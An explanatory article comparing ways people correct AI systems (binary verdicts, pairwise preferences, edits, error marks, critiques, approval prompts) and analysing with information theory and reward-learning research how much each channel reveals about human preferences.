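# Approve/Reject Buttons and Richer Ways for People to Correct AI

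## What are the ways of correcting an AI, and what does each one record?

People correct AI systems in many ways. A chatbot user might click a thumbs-down button, a paid annotator might pick the better of two answers, a programmer might refuse to let a coding agent run a command, or a translator might rewrite half a sentence of machine output. Developers use some of these corrections to train models. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and a training procedure then makes the highly rated ones more likely. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that RLHF had by then become the main way to fine-tune large language models, the systems behind chatbots, before release. Other corrections are never used for training and only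 stop an action or repair a single document.

A feedback channel is the form in which a correction reaches the system. The system gets only what the channel records. Someone who clicks "reject" may know exactly what is wrong and why, but the click records only the rejection.

### One leaflet, five records

In an invented example, a pharmacist asks an AI assistant for a leaflet to go with a prescription. The draft is clear, friendly and well laid out, but it lists the maximum dose as 8 tablets in 24 hours instead of the prescribed 4. The pharmacist notices the error and can respond through any of five channels.

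| Channel | What the pharmacist does | What the record holds, besides the request |
|---|---|---|
| Binary verdict: a yes/no judgement of one output | Clicks "reject" | The draft, and "no" |
| Pairwise preference: a choice of the better of two outputs | Asks for another draft and picks that one | Both drafts, and "second better than first" |
| Edit: a changed version of the output | Replaces 8 with 4 | The draft before and after the change |
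| Error mark: a flag on the wrong part, with no replacement | Highlights the 8 | The draft, the position of the 8, and "wrong" |
| Critique: a statement in words of what is wrong, perhaps with a reason or a remedy | Writes "copy doses from the prescription, never from memory" | The draft, and that sentence |

The rejection doesn't record what was wrong. The record would look the same if the leaflet were too long or in the wrong language. Two drafts usually differ in many ways, and the choice doesn't record which difference decided it. Lambert also points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on screen and need not be correct. If the second draft says 6 tablets, the pharmacist may well prefer it, and a leaflet with an unsafe dose goes into the data as the preferred answer.

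The edit records where the error is and the correct value, but not the reason for the change. It doesn't show whether the answer is 4 because this prescription says so or because 4 is the limit for everyone who takes this medicine. The error mark records where the error is, but not the correct value. The critique gives the reason, which applies to every leaflet the assistant will write, but this critique doesn't include the number 4 or identify the line that needs changing.

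A thumbs up or down carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Products often store much more context with it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when someone clicks thumbs up or down in Claude, the company keeps the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. OpenAI also attaches the whole conversation to a thumbs up or down in ChatGPT, and users who have opted out of training can still send one.

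### Stopping, fixing and changing

A correction can be meant to stop an action, fix an output, or change future behaviour. For the pharmacist, this means stopping the leaflet from being printed, correcting the number on it, or making sure next week's leaflets are right. Changing 8 to 4 fixes this leaflet immediately, but it affects next week's only if somebody stores the edit or trains the AI on it.

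An approval prompt is a request to approve or reject an agent's next action. A rejection may only stop that action. Suppose the assistant can print, but its software requires the pharmacist's approval first. If the pharmacist rejects the leaflet, it isn't printed, but the 8 is still in the draft, the model is unchanged, and the next leaflet can contain the same mistake.

Anthropic documents a prompt from Claude Code, its programming agent. The agent wants to run a project's tests, and the screen shows the command with four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to a mode in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the person; and no. A plain "no" ends the agent's turn. If the programmer adds a comment to the "no", the software passes it to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the agent keeps working.

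When a programmer chooses "Don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a permission rule that holds in later sessions on the same project. The program enforces this rule, and the model's own judgement doesn't change. The four options include a lasting yes but not a lasting no, so a programmer who wants a standing refusal has to write the rule in a separate dialog. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 deployed agent systems, 15 of which ask for approval while the agent runs. The most common design was a yes/no choice that the system can remember, and each remembered yes lets the agent do more without asking.

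Some software lets a person make the fix in the approval prompt. LangChain, whose tools developers use to build agents, lets a person approve an action, edit it before it runs, reject it with a message, or respond. With an edit, the pharmacist could change the dose in the print request, which would both stop the bad action and fix it. LangChain warns, though, that large edits can lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool again. "Respond" is for when the agent has asked the person a question, and the reply takes the place of a tool's result. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the model would receive the message as a successful result rather than as a refusal, which is how it would receive a rejection message.

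Corrections can also change future behaviour without any training. According to Anthropic's guide to the agent's memory, Claude Code loads two kinds of text at the start of every session: instruction files that people write, and notes that the model writes for itself from their corrections. Either could include a rule such as "Copy doses from the prescription, never from memory." The model treats both as context, and nothing forces it to follow them. It follows long files less reliably, and when two instructions conflict, it may pick one arbitrarily.

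An AI can learn only a limited amount from a stop. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats emergency stops as a supplement to other feedback, because a stop prevents bad behaviour but gives very little information about good behaviour. The survey also separates corrections, which people make after the agent has finished, from interventions, which they make while it acts. An intervention leaves no complete original to compare with. For example, a pharmacist who stops the assistant mid-sentence never learns which number it would have written.

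### How feedback becomes training

Where developers do train on feedback, the standard procedure has four steps.

1. **Outputs.** The model under training writes leaflets for many requests, often two or more for each. Researchers call this model the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs or actions.
2. **Labels.** People judge the leaflets through one of the channels.
3. **Reward model.** Developers train a separate model to predict those judgements. It gives each leaflet a score, the reward. The score stands in for the person's true reward function, the rule by which that person would rate any leaflet, which nobody can observe directly.
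4. **Policy update.** A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its leaflets score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

Developers then repeat the cycle with fresh outputs. The reward model mainly saves human effort, since the policy produces far more outputs during training than people could label. Without it, training would also have to pause for each label. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the labels.

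With pairwise preferences, the reward model needs a rule connecting scores to choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the leaflet with 4 tablets a score of 2 and the leaflet with 8 tablets a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the pharmacist picks the safe leaflet is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same chance, because the formula uses only the difference. The remaining 27% allows for slips and differences of taste. If the scores were reversed early in training, the model would assign only a 27% chance to the pharmacist's actual choice. Training adjusts the model to make all the recorded choices, taken together,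 as probable as possible, which raises the safe leaflet's score relative to the other.

The formula has no term for doses. If the safe leaflets in the data are also the shorter ones, a reward model that favours brevity will fit the choices as well as one that favours safety.

Feedback from the other channels has to be converted first, and the conversion can lose most of what the person gave. Verdicts become numbers that the reward model learns to predict. An edit can serve as an example to imitate, or as a comparison in which the corrected leaflet beats the original; Kaufmann and colleagues describe both uses. For comments, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that turns each one into −1, 0 or +1. That classifier would at best turn the pharmacist's critique into −1, the same result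 as a click on "reject". Ratings on a scale can lose detail too. Lambert notes that in early work on Claude, annotators placed their preference between two answers on an eight-point scale, which the developers reduced to a binary signal before training the reward model. The model can therefore learn no more from a correction than the interface records, and may learn less.

### The other ways interfaces differ

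Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers on human feedback to agents and sorted the feedback along nine dimensions. The leaflet can illustrate all nine.

| Dimension | Possible values | In the leaflet case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, none | A rejection evaluates, an edit instructs, a critique describes |
| Expression | Explicit, implicit | A click; a frown at the screen |
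| Engagement | Proactive, reactive | An unprompted complaint; an answer to "rate this draft" |
| Relation | Absolute, relative | One draft alone; one draft against another |
| Content level | Instance, feature, meta | "This leaflet is bad"; "doses must match the prescription"; "I haven't seen the prescription" |
| Actuality | Observed, hypothetical | The draft on screen; leaflets nobody has written yet |
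| Granularity in time | Step, segment, episode, entire behaviour | The digit; the sentence; the leaflet; the assistant's habits |
| Size of the choice set | Binary, discrete, infinite | Two buttons; a five-point scale; free text |
| Exclusivity | Single, mixed | The label alone; the label plus an automatic dose check |

They then place the established types of feedback on this grid. Quantitative feedback covers verdicts and ratings, comparative feedback covers choices and rankings, and corrective feedback covers edits. Demonstrative feedback would be the pharmacist writing the whole leaflet. Descriptive feedback concerns features of the output, so it includes critiques. Error marks have no separate type but probably fit best as quantitative feedback on a very small piece of text. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a comparison as the relative version of a rating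 and a correction as the relative version of a demonstration. It also adds a sixth type, the descriptive preference, as the relative version of a description.

Researchers don't entirely agree on how to classify feedback. Metz and colleagues count natural language as implicit because software has to interpret it, while Kaufmann and colleagues count it as explicit because the person means it as feedback.

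Approval systems also differ in what they show the person who is judging. Most of the systems that Wang and colleagues examined ask about a single command or call. Devin, an autonomous coding agent, asks first about its plan and later about the finished code change. This difference could determine whether the pharmacist notices the wrong dose. Neither the plan "draft the leaflet, check its length, print it" nor the prompt "Print leaflet?" contains a dose to object to. The pharmacist would see the 8 only by looking at the leaflet's text. Wang and colleagues found that file edits and plans come with the most informative displays, such as a line-by-line view of changes, while the far more common prompts for single commands tend to show the least.

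People who check an AI's results carefully may not check its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. One possible reason is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many prompts. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentage may not hold for developers at large. But the gap is harder to attribute to who responded, because the comparison is between two habits of the same people.

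The methods also differ in timing, since a thumbs-up or thumbs-down comes after the output and an approval prompt comes before the action. Some prompts appear at every step. Others appear only when the agent tries to leave a sandbox (a walled-off environment where it can do little damage), when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns, when the software estimates a high risk, or when the agent's confidence drops. A filter for dangerous commands would almost certainly let the leaflet through, because printing a document is not a dangerous command.

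The meaning of feedback depends partly on whether the person was asked for it. A pharmacist who must rate every draft also rates the ordinary ones, while one who clicks a thumb unasked probably found the draft either very good or very bad. Metz and colleagues advise taking this into account when interpreting unrequested feedback. A pharmacist who gives no feedback may have agreed with the draft or may never have looked at it.

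Finally, interfaces differ in whether they let people decline to choose. Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, has a "tie" button, while a scale with an even number of points rules ties out. Kaufmann and colleagues report that developers usually record "equally good" as a fifty-fifty preference, and that some add an "incomparable" option and drop those pairs from the data. Suppose an annotator who can't see the prescription compares two leaflets, one with a dose of 4 tablets and one with a dose of 8. The annotator can't tell which dose is right. If the interface doesn't let them say so, they will probably pick the better-written leaflet, and the record will look exactly like a judgement about the dose.

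## How much information does one piece of feedback carry?

A click on "approve" or "reject" carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. The amount depends on how predictable the click is and how closely it reflects what the person wants, both of which information theory can measure.

### Entropy and mutual information

An answer carries more information the less likely it was. If its probability was p, it carries log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose the pharmacist from the leaflet example rejects one draft in ten. A rejection then carries 3.3 bits and an approval only 0.15. The entropy of the answer is the average of these values, weighted by how often each answer occurs:

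$$H(A)=\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(a)}$$

For this pharmacist the entropy is 0.47 bits per click. It would reach one bit only if the pharmacist rejected half the drafts.

Entropy counts all unpredictability, whatever its cause. A pharmacist who flips a coin before each click produces a full bit of entropy, and none of it concerns the leaflets. Mutual information counts only the part of the answer A that depends on the person's wishes W:

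$$I(W;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid W)$$

The last term is the entropy left in the answer when you already know the wishes. In the coin example, knowing the wishes doesn't help predict the click, so both terms are one bit and the mutual information is zero.

So there are three different amounts of information: the most a channel can carry, what the answers actually carry, and what they carry about the person's wishes. For written comments, these can differ greatly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 20-word comment could carry up to 266 bits. Real sentences are much more predictable than random words, so a typical comment carries far less. A complaint that the printer is out of paper carries almost no information about how the pharmacist wants leaflets written.

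### Guessing a four-digit code

In another invented example, a learner has to guess the four-digit code to a lock, which the owner knows. All 10,000 codes are equally likely, so the learner is missing log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of information.

If the owner answers each guess only with "right" or "wrong", the learner will need about 5,000 guesses on average and may need 10,000. The first answer will almost certainly be "wrong", so its entropy is only about 0.0015 bits, although the channel could carry a whole bit. More detailed answers speed things up enormously:

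| Owner's answer to each guess | Information in the first answer | Most guesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, for the whole code | 0.0015 bits | 10,000 |
| Position of the first wrong digit | 0.52 bits | 37 |
| A right/wrong mark on every digit | 1.88 bits | 10 |
| Position of the first wrong digit, and its correct value | 3.69 bits | 5 |

If the owner marks each digit right or wrong, the learner can test all four places at once by trying 0000, then 1111, and so on. If the owner states the code, that one message carries all 13.3 bits, and the learner can open the lock on the first try.

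The top row is so slow because of what the learner can ask, not because the answers are yes or no. If the learner could ask questions like "Is the code below 5000?", each answer would halve the candidates, and fourteen questions would always be enough. But the button under an AI's draft only lets a person say whether that draft is acceptable.

The lock is the worst case for approve/reject verdicts, because a failed guess of 0000 gives no clue about 0001. A rejected leaflet is at least some evidence against similar leaflets, and a model whose drafts are acceptable half the time can get close to one bit from each verdict. The gap in information between verdicts and richer feedback is largest when success is rare and requires several things to be right at once.

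### What mistakes cost

Unlike the lock's owner, people judging AI outputs make mistakes. Suppose two drafts are equally likely to be the better one, and a person picks the better one 75% of the time. The person's answer has one bit of entropy, but someone who already knew which draft was better would still have 0.81 bits of uncertainty about that answer. The comparison therefore carries only 0.19 bits about which draft is better. If the lock's owner answered questions like "below 5000?" this unreliably, the learner would need at least 70 or so answers, instead of fourteen, to be confident of the code.

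Information can also be lost before the person answers. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models feedback as a chain in which wishes shape a judgement and the judgement shapes a signal. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, the signal can't carry more information about the wishes than the judgement does. If a pharmacist skims the leaflet and misses the 8, a comment box won't recover that information.

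Cao also derives a minimum error rate that extra training labels can't reduce. For 10,000 equally likely codes and a signal of at most one bit, that minimum is 85%. It applies when each signal has to identify a new wish. If the wish stays the same, as the code does, the answers to separate questions add up, and the minimum falls to zero after fourteen good ones.

### Reading feedback as a choice

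The Bradley–Terry model covers only choices between two outputs. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed one procedure for many kinds of feedback. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice among options by someone who tends to choose whatever leads to higher reward.

1. **Options.** The learner lists what the person could have done. In a comparison, the options are the two outputs on the screen. With an off switch, they are pressing it and leaving it alone. With a correction, they are all the corrections the person could have made.
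2. **Grounding.** A reward function scores behaviour, and a button press isn't behaviour of the AI. A grounding function, ψ, therefore maps each option to something the AI would do. Leaving the switch alone maps to the path the robot was about to follow. Pressing it maps to the path so far, followed by standing still.
3. **Choice.** The learner assumes that better options are exponentially more likely. If C is the set of options and r the reward function, the chance of choosing c is given by the Boltzmann formula:

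$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

4. **Update.** The learner multiplies its earlier belief in each reward function by the chance that someone with that reward function would have made this choice. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule:

$$P(r\mid c)\propto P(c\mid r)\,P(r)$$

The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

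Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to two reward functions. Under one, walking around a rug scores 2 and walking across it scores 1. Under the other, the scores are reversed. A person picks the path around the rug. With β = 1, the probability of the rug-avoiding function rises from 50% to 73%. With β = 3 it rises to 95%, and with β = 0 it stays at 50%.

### What each channel rules out

Jeon and colleagues compare types of feedback in a small grid where a robot has to reach a goal near a rug. The reward function has separate weights for going on the rug, getting it dirty, and reaching the goal. In the simplest version, the person never makes mistakes, so each piece of feedback rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better than the one the person chose.

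| Feedback | Options | Reward functions ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: the path around the rug beats the path across it | Two paths, both ending at the goal | Those that favour going on the rug |
| Correction: the person pushes the robot's path away from the rug | All the ways to push the path, all ending at the goal | Those that favour going on the rug or getting it dirty |
| Demonstration: the person shows the whole path | Every possible path, including those that miss the goal | Those that favour going on the rug, getting it dirty or missing the goal |
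| Off: the person stops the robot | Standing still from now on, or finishing the planned path | Those under which finishing the path beats standing still |

Of the four pieces of feedback, only the demonstration shows that the goal is worth reaching. In the comparison and the correction, every option reaches the goal, so the person's choice doesn't show whether reaching it is worthwhile.

Many reward functions are consistent with pressing the off switch. If the robot was about to cross the rug to the goal, the press rules out reward functions where the reward for reaching the goal outweighs the penalty for crossing the rug, but not those where the rug is harmless and the goal itself is bad.

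Jeon and colleagues also use the procedure to interpret a thumbs-down in an unusual way. They treat it as a preference for the behaviour the person expected over the behaviour they got, because experiments have found that people reward and punish relative to what they expected. The learner has to guess the expected behaviour, which it may never have seen.

When people give instructions in words, their options include everything they could have said. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water." But somebody who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so, and a learner that considers the instructions the person didn't give can infer that they probably didn't want this.

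The way a person chooses to give feedback can also be informative. In a simulation with lava on the grid, the person could either correct the robot or switch it off. When every available correction led through lava, switching it off was the sensible choice. A learner that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad, and its later behaviour improved. But assuming that the person had chosen between the two options for a reason did harm when the simulated person picked at random. In a real product, a rejection from a pharmacist who could easily have edited the leaflet might mean something different from a rejection where "no" was the only way to object, but it could also just mean that the pharmacist was in a hurry.

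### Which channel carries most depends on the person

Demonstrations may not always carry the most information. Jeon and colleagues found that when a learner could choose what kind of feedback to ask for, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. However, they tested this with simulated people who made no errors.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) varied how reliably simulated people chose. Demonstrations carried the most information when people were accurate, but comparisons carried more than demonstrations when people were very noisy, even when β, the reliability parameter, was the same for both. Someone giving a careless demonstration can take any of a huge number of paths, many of them uninformative. A comparison has only two possible answers, and the learner can pick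 a pair for which either answer would be useful.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. In the rug example, a learner that assumes β = 3 becomes 95% sure of the wrong reward function after the person makes a single mistake. They recommend estimating β separately for each channel, using tasks where the learner already knows the right answer. In a test with seven people, this improved learning from demonstrations, which were hard to give because the controls were slippery. It mattered less for comparisons, where people rarely made mistakes. A toy task with seven people is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but the direction matches the simulations.

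The ranking can also change with the amount of feedback. A single demonstration can carry more information than a single comparison, because it sets the chosen path against every other path from the same starting point, like many comparisons at once. But comparisons can also pair paths from different starting points, which demonstrations and corrections can't do. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, with error-free answers, the full set of comparisons therefore leaves fewer reward functions possible than the full set of demonstrations or of corrections.

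### When the learner assumes the wrong options

The main weakness of this approach is that the options the person chose from are often not recorded. A comparison includes both options, but for a demonstration, an edit or a comment, the learner has to assume what else the person might have done.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging. The shop also has a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but the shopper never noticed it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

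They then tested this with simulated people who showed a robot paths through grids containing lava. The loss depended on how the options the robot assumed differed from the person's real ones. It was largest, averaging 2.06 units of reward, when the person's real options lacked the best path and included some the robot didn't know about. The average fell to 0.23 when the best path was missing but the robot's list included everything the person could do. In most runs the wrong assumption caused no loss, but the largest loss was 24.7.

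In the worst cases, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. For example, a person who could choose only between two bad paths picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly assumed that the person could also have chosen shorter paths with less lava, so it inferred that they wanted a long walk through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a learner should err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the most harmful kind of mismatch less likely. This isn't always safe, though, as the robot in the peanut example went wrong by assuming an option the shopper never considered. The experiments also used mostly random sets of options, and real people probably overlook options in more systematic ways.

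The same problem would affect an AI that learned from approval prompts. Treating a "yes" as a choice over "no" assumes that the person seriously considered "no". If a programmer has stopped reading the prompts, "yes" is the only option they are really considering, so the click carries no information about the command.

### When words beat scores

Comments have the largest set of possible messages, so in principle they can carry the most information. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a learner can benefit from the extra information.

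In the model, the learner tries an action and receives a comment. Each action has a score that the learner never sees. The learner considers a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a text that describes the problem in enough detail to determine the score of every action. For the lock, a hypothesis is just a code.

A hypothesis verifier checks each hypothesis against the comment and returns 0 if they are consistent or a penalty of up to 1 if they aren't. If the learner guesses 4071 and the owner replies "the first digit is right", the verifier penalises the 9,000 codes that don't start with 4. The other 1,000 pass, which means only that this comment doesn't contradict them.

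The transfer eluder dimension measures how hard the problem is with a given kind of comment. Suppose the learner has already tried the actions a₁ to aₙ. A new action a depends on them if any two hypotheses that the earlier comments can't tell apart also predict nearly the same score for a. In symbols, for hypotheses η and η′ and a small tolerance ε, a depends on the earlier actions if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{O\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}[\ell(a_i,O,\eta)]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le\varepsilon^2 \;\Rightarrow\; |r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\varepsilon$$

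Here ℓ is the verifier's penalty, r is the score, and O is a comment the learner might receive if η′ were true. ℓ^min is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis could get on such comments, so the sum is the extra penalty η would get if η′ were true. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest list of actions in which no action depends on the ones before it, at some tolerance of ε or more. If that list is short, a few comments are enough to predict the scores of all the other actions.

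Xu and colleagues calculate this dimension for a reasoning problem with L steps and S possible choices at each step. If the learner is told only whether the whole solution is right, the dimension can be on the order of S^L. If it is told where the first mistake is, the dimension falls to S × L. If it is also told the correction, the dimension falls to L, and if it is shown the full solution, to a constant. For a four-place code with ten possible digits in each place, these come to about 10,000, 40, 4 and 1, close to the counts for the lock. The advantage of more detailed feedback is exponential because L is in the exponent only in the first case. With 20 places, the dimension is 10²⁰ for a yes/no answer on the whole code and 200 for the position of the first mistake.

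They also prove that, by this measure, learning from comments is no harder than learning from scores, as long as any difference in score between two hypotheses shows up in the comments. Their algorithm, HELiX, discards hypotheses that the comments contradict. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest score under any of them. Its average shortfall per try, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero if the measure is finite and the set of hypotheses isn't too complex.

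These guarantees depend on strong assumptions about the comments and the learner:

- The true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, and the learner can work out what score each hypothesis gives to each action.
- The learner can tell whether a comment is consistent with a hypothesis.
- The comments are unbiased, meaning that on average no rival hypothesis fits them better than the true one does.

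The last assumption allows individual comments to be wrong or misread, as long as the errors don't lean in one direction. A pharmacist who writes "too long" whenever something feels off would violate this assumption. The learner would start to discard the true hypothesis, and more such comments would only make it more confident in that mistake. Small systematic errors in interpretation weaken the guarantee gradually, because they add some loss on every further try. Casper and colleagues doubt that interpretation is easy in practice, because people speak imprecisely and language use differs across cultures.

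Xu and colleagues tested HELiX on Battleship and Minesweeper, using a language model to propose hypotheses and score actions. HELiX did better than a version of the same model that formed one hypothesis at a time and acted on it. Both versions received the same feedback, so the result supports the algorithm but isn't evidence that feedback in words works better than scores. The feedback also came from the game software, so it was always correct about where the ships were.

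Some evidence comes from people teaching a robot arm. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) had people either choose between two movements or comment on one, for instance "move farther from the stove". Their algorithm infers from such a comment that the requested movement is better than the original, and that this change probably matters more than others the person could have asked for. Users rated the results of learning from comments 23.9% higher on average than those of learning from choices, and the method was 11.3% more time-efficient.

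That advantage is real, but much smaller than the gap between 10,000 guesses and 10. One likely reason is that "farther from the stove" concerns a single feature and doesn't give a distance. The trained system also misread about one comment in six. In two simulated environments, it matched comments to the right direction of change in 84.9% and 82.9% of new cases.

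## What can yes/no answers and comparisons never settle, however many are collected?

Collecting more labels can make up for how little information each answer carries, but it can't supply information that the answers never record. To find these gaps, theorists assume that people are attentive, see everything that matters and answer as many questions as needed. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Yes/no answers and pairwise comparisons generally don't identify how strongly people prefer one output to another or what it means when they disagree.

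### Strength of preference

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models that differ on three requests. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use a case like this:

| Request | Better answer | Value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A medical question | Model A's, which avoids a dangerous error | 100 |
| A second request | Model B's, which has better style | 0.2 |
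| A third request | Model B's, which has better style | 0.2 |

Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is worth far more, because 100 outweighs 0.4. Pairwise preferences record only which answer won, so the data doesn't include the last column.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that learns only from such comparisons can always find the model the developer would like best. The proof is short:

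1. Take two models that differ on only two requests. Model A answers the first one better, and model B answers the second one better.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on both of those judgements. One cares more about the first request and prefers A overall. The other cares more about the second and prefers B.
3. Both developers give the same answer to every comparison, so their datasets are identical.
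4. A training method that receives identical data picks the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model.

The argument also applies to approve/reject verdicts, since two developers can reject exactly the same answers and still disagree about which fault is worst.

This matters because training improves some answers while making others worse, and we can't tell from the data which of these trade-offs are good. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model. The average error fell, but 27% of the examples ended up worse than they started.

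Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show how serious this limitation can be. In their setup, a model has a fixed set of strategies, and training changes only which one it uses for each request. There are far more possible requests than the model can tell apart, so many must share a strategy.

For example, suppose a model must either answer ten maths questions directly or double-check its work on all of them. On nine, the direct answer is correct and more pleasant to read, which makes it better by 1 point each time. On the tenth, double-checking prevents an error, which makes it better by 100 points. Answering directly wins nine of the ten comparisons, but double-checking is better overall by 91 points.

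Zhao and colleagues prove that for any model of this kind and any training method, there are preferences that lead to a bad result even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. In those cases, the best achievable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They also tested for the effect on 50 maths and reasoning questions, asking a language model to act as annotator and choose between two correct answers, one of which included backtracking to check the work. The model chose the direct answer in a large majority of cases. Real annotators might choose differently, but the result fits the theory, because backtracking is often unnecessary on any one question but still useful across all of them.

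### Asking people how much

The obvious remedy is cardinal feedback, which says how much better one output is. Whitfill and Slocum asked people for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas five stars out of five needn't be five times as good as one. The reward model then learns to match the amounts. If w is the amount for replacing answer y with answer y′ to request x, training minimises

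$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y'_i)-r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big)^2$$

With enough accurate amounts, covering every request and answer, this procedure does always find the developer's preferred model.

Five labellers together made more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that naming an amount made each label take roughly 6–10% longer. Nobody paid anything, and for some labels the unit was a reference improvement instead of money. On a small set of shared examples, the labellers agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

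A model trained on the amounts predicted the amounts in judgements held back from training with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which answer won. A model trained to predict amounts should predict them better, so this mainly shows that the amounts weren't just noise and that the comparisons hadn't already captured them.

The more important question is whether the trained models were better. Whitfill and Slocum compared DPO with a version that uses the amounts:

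| Test | Comparisons only | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the model that the labeller preferred overall | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Ranked the preferred answer higher, counting all pairs equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighting pairs by the amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
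| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row is the most direct test of the theorem. The models in it differed on only three requests, so labellers could say which whole model they preferred. In the 48 cases out of 401 where the two methods disagreed, the version with amounts was right 92% of the time and the other 33%. (Both could be right if the labeller had no preference.)

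The other rows come from training a full chatbot. As expected, the version with amounts got about the same number of pairs right, but more of the important ones and fewer of the stylistic ones. These figures are shaky, though. When Whitfill and Slocum weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the second row changed from 51.1% and 51.6% to 50% and 65%. When they strengthened it, both methods fell to 34%. The version with amounts did as well or better in all nine of these checks, so the direction of the difference is better supported than its size. The two methods scored almost the same on tests of knowledge such as MMLU.

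In a further experiment, a reward model was used as the labeller and supplied exact amounts. The version with amounts scored 50% higher and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. This is roughly the best case, because no human labeller is that consistent.

Developers may not need people to judge how much better one answer is than the other for every pair. Zhao and colleagues point to a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor and needs only a few of these cardinal judgements. The number needed grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. People could provide some of this information by flagging especially bad answers.

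Graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" are also easy to collect. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on them, and the models predict the strength of new preferences to within one grade about 85% of the time. But grades only rank preferences by strength, so they don't show how many "slightly better" answers make up for one that is "much worse".

### Does noise reveal strength?

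Defenders of comparisons can reasonably reply that people choose less consistently when two outputs are close in quality, so how often they prefer one output should show how much better they think it is. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 73% win rate corresponds to a difference of 1 unit of reward, and a 95% win rate to a difference of about 3.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) study an agent that moves through an environment and collects reward at each step, while a person compares its paths. For each kind of data, they work out which changes to the reward function would leave the data exactly the same, however much is collected. "Boltzmann noise" here means choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known reliability.

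| Unlimited data | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Choices with Boltzmann noise between any two stretches of path | Only the reward for steps that can't happen |
| Choices with Boltzmann noise between whole paths | The reward for steps the agent can't reach, and some shifts of reward between earlier and later steps that cancel out over a path |
| Error-free choices between any two stretches of path | At least the scale of the reward; in some environments, everything except the order of the steps' rewards and which of them are zero |
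| Error-free choices between gambles over whole paths | The same as for noisy choices between whole paths, plus the scale |

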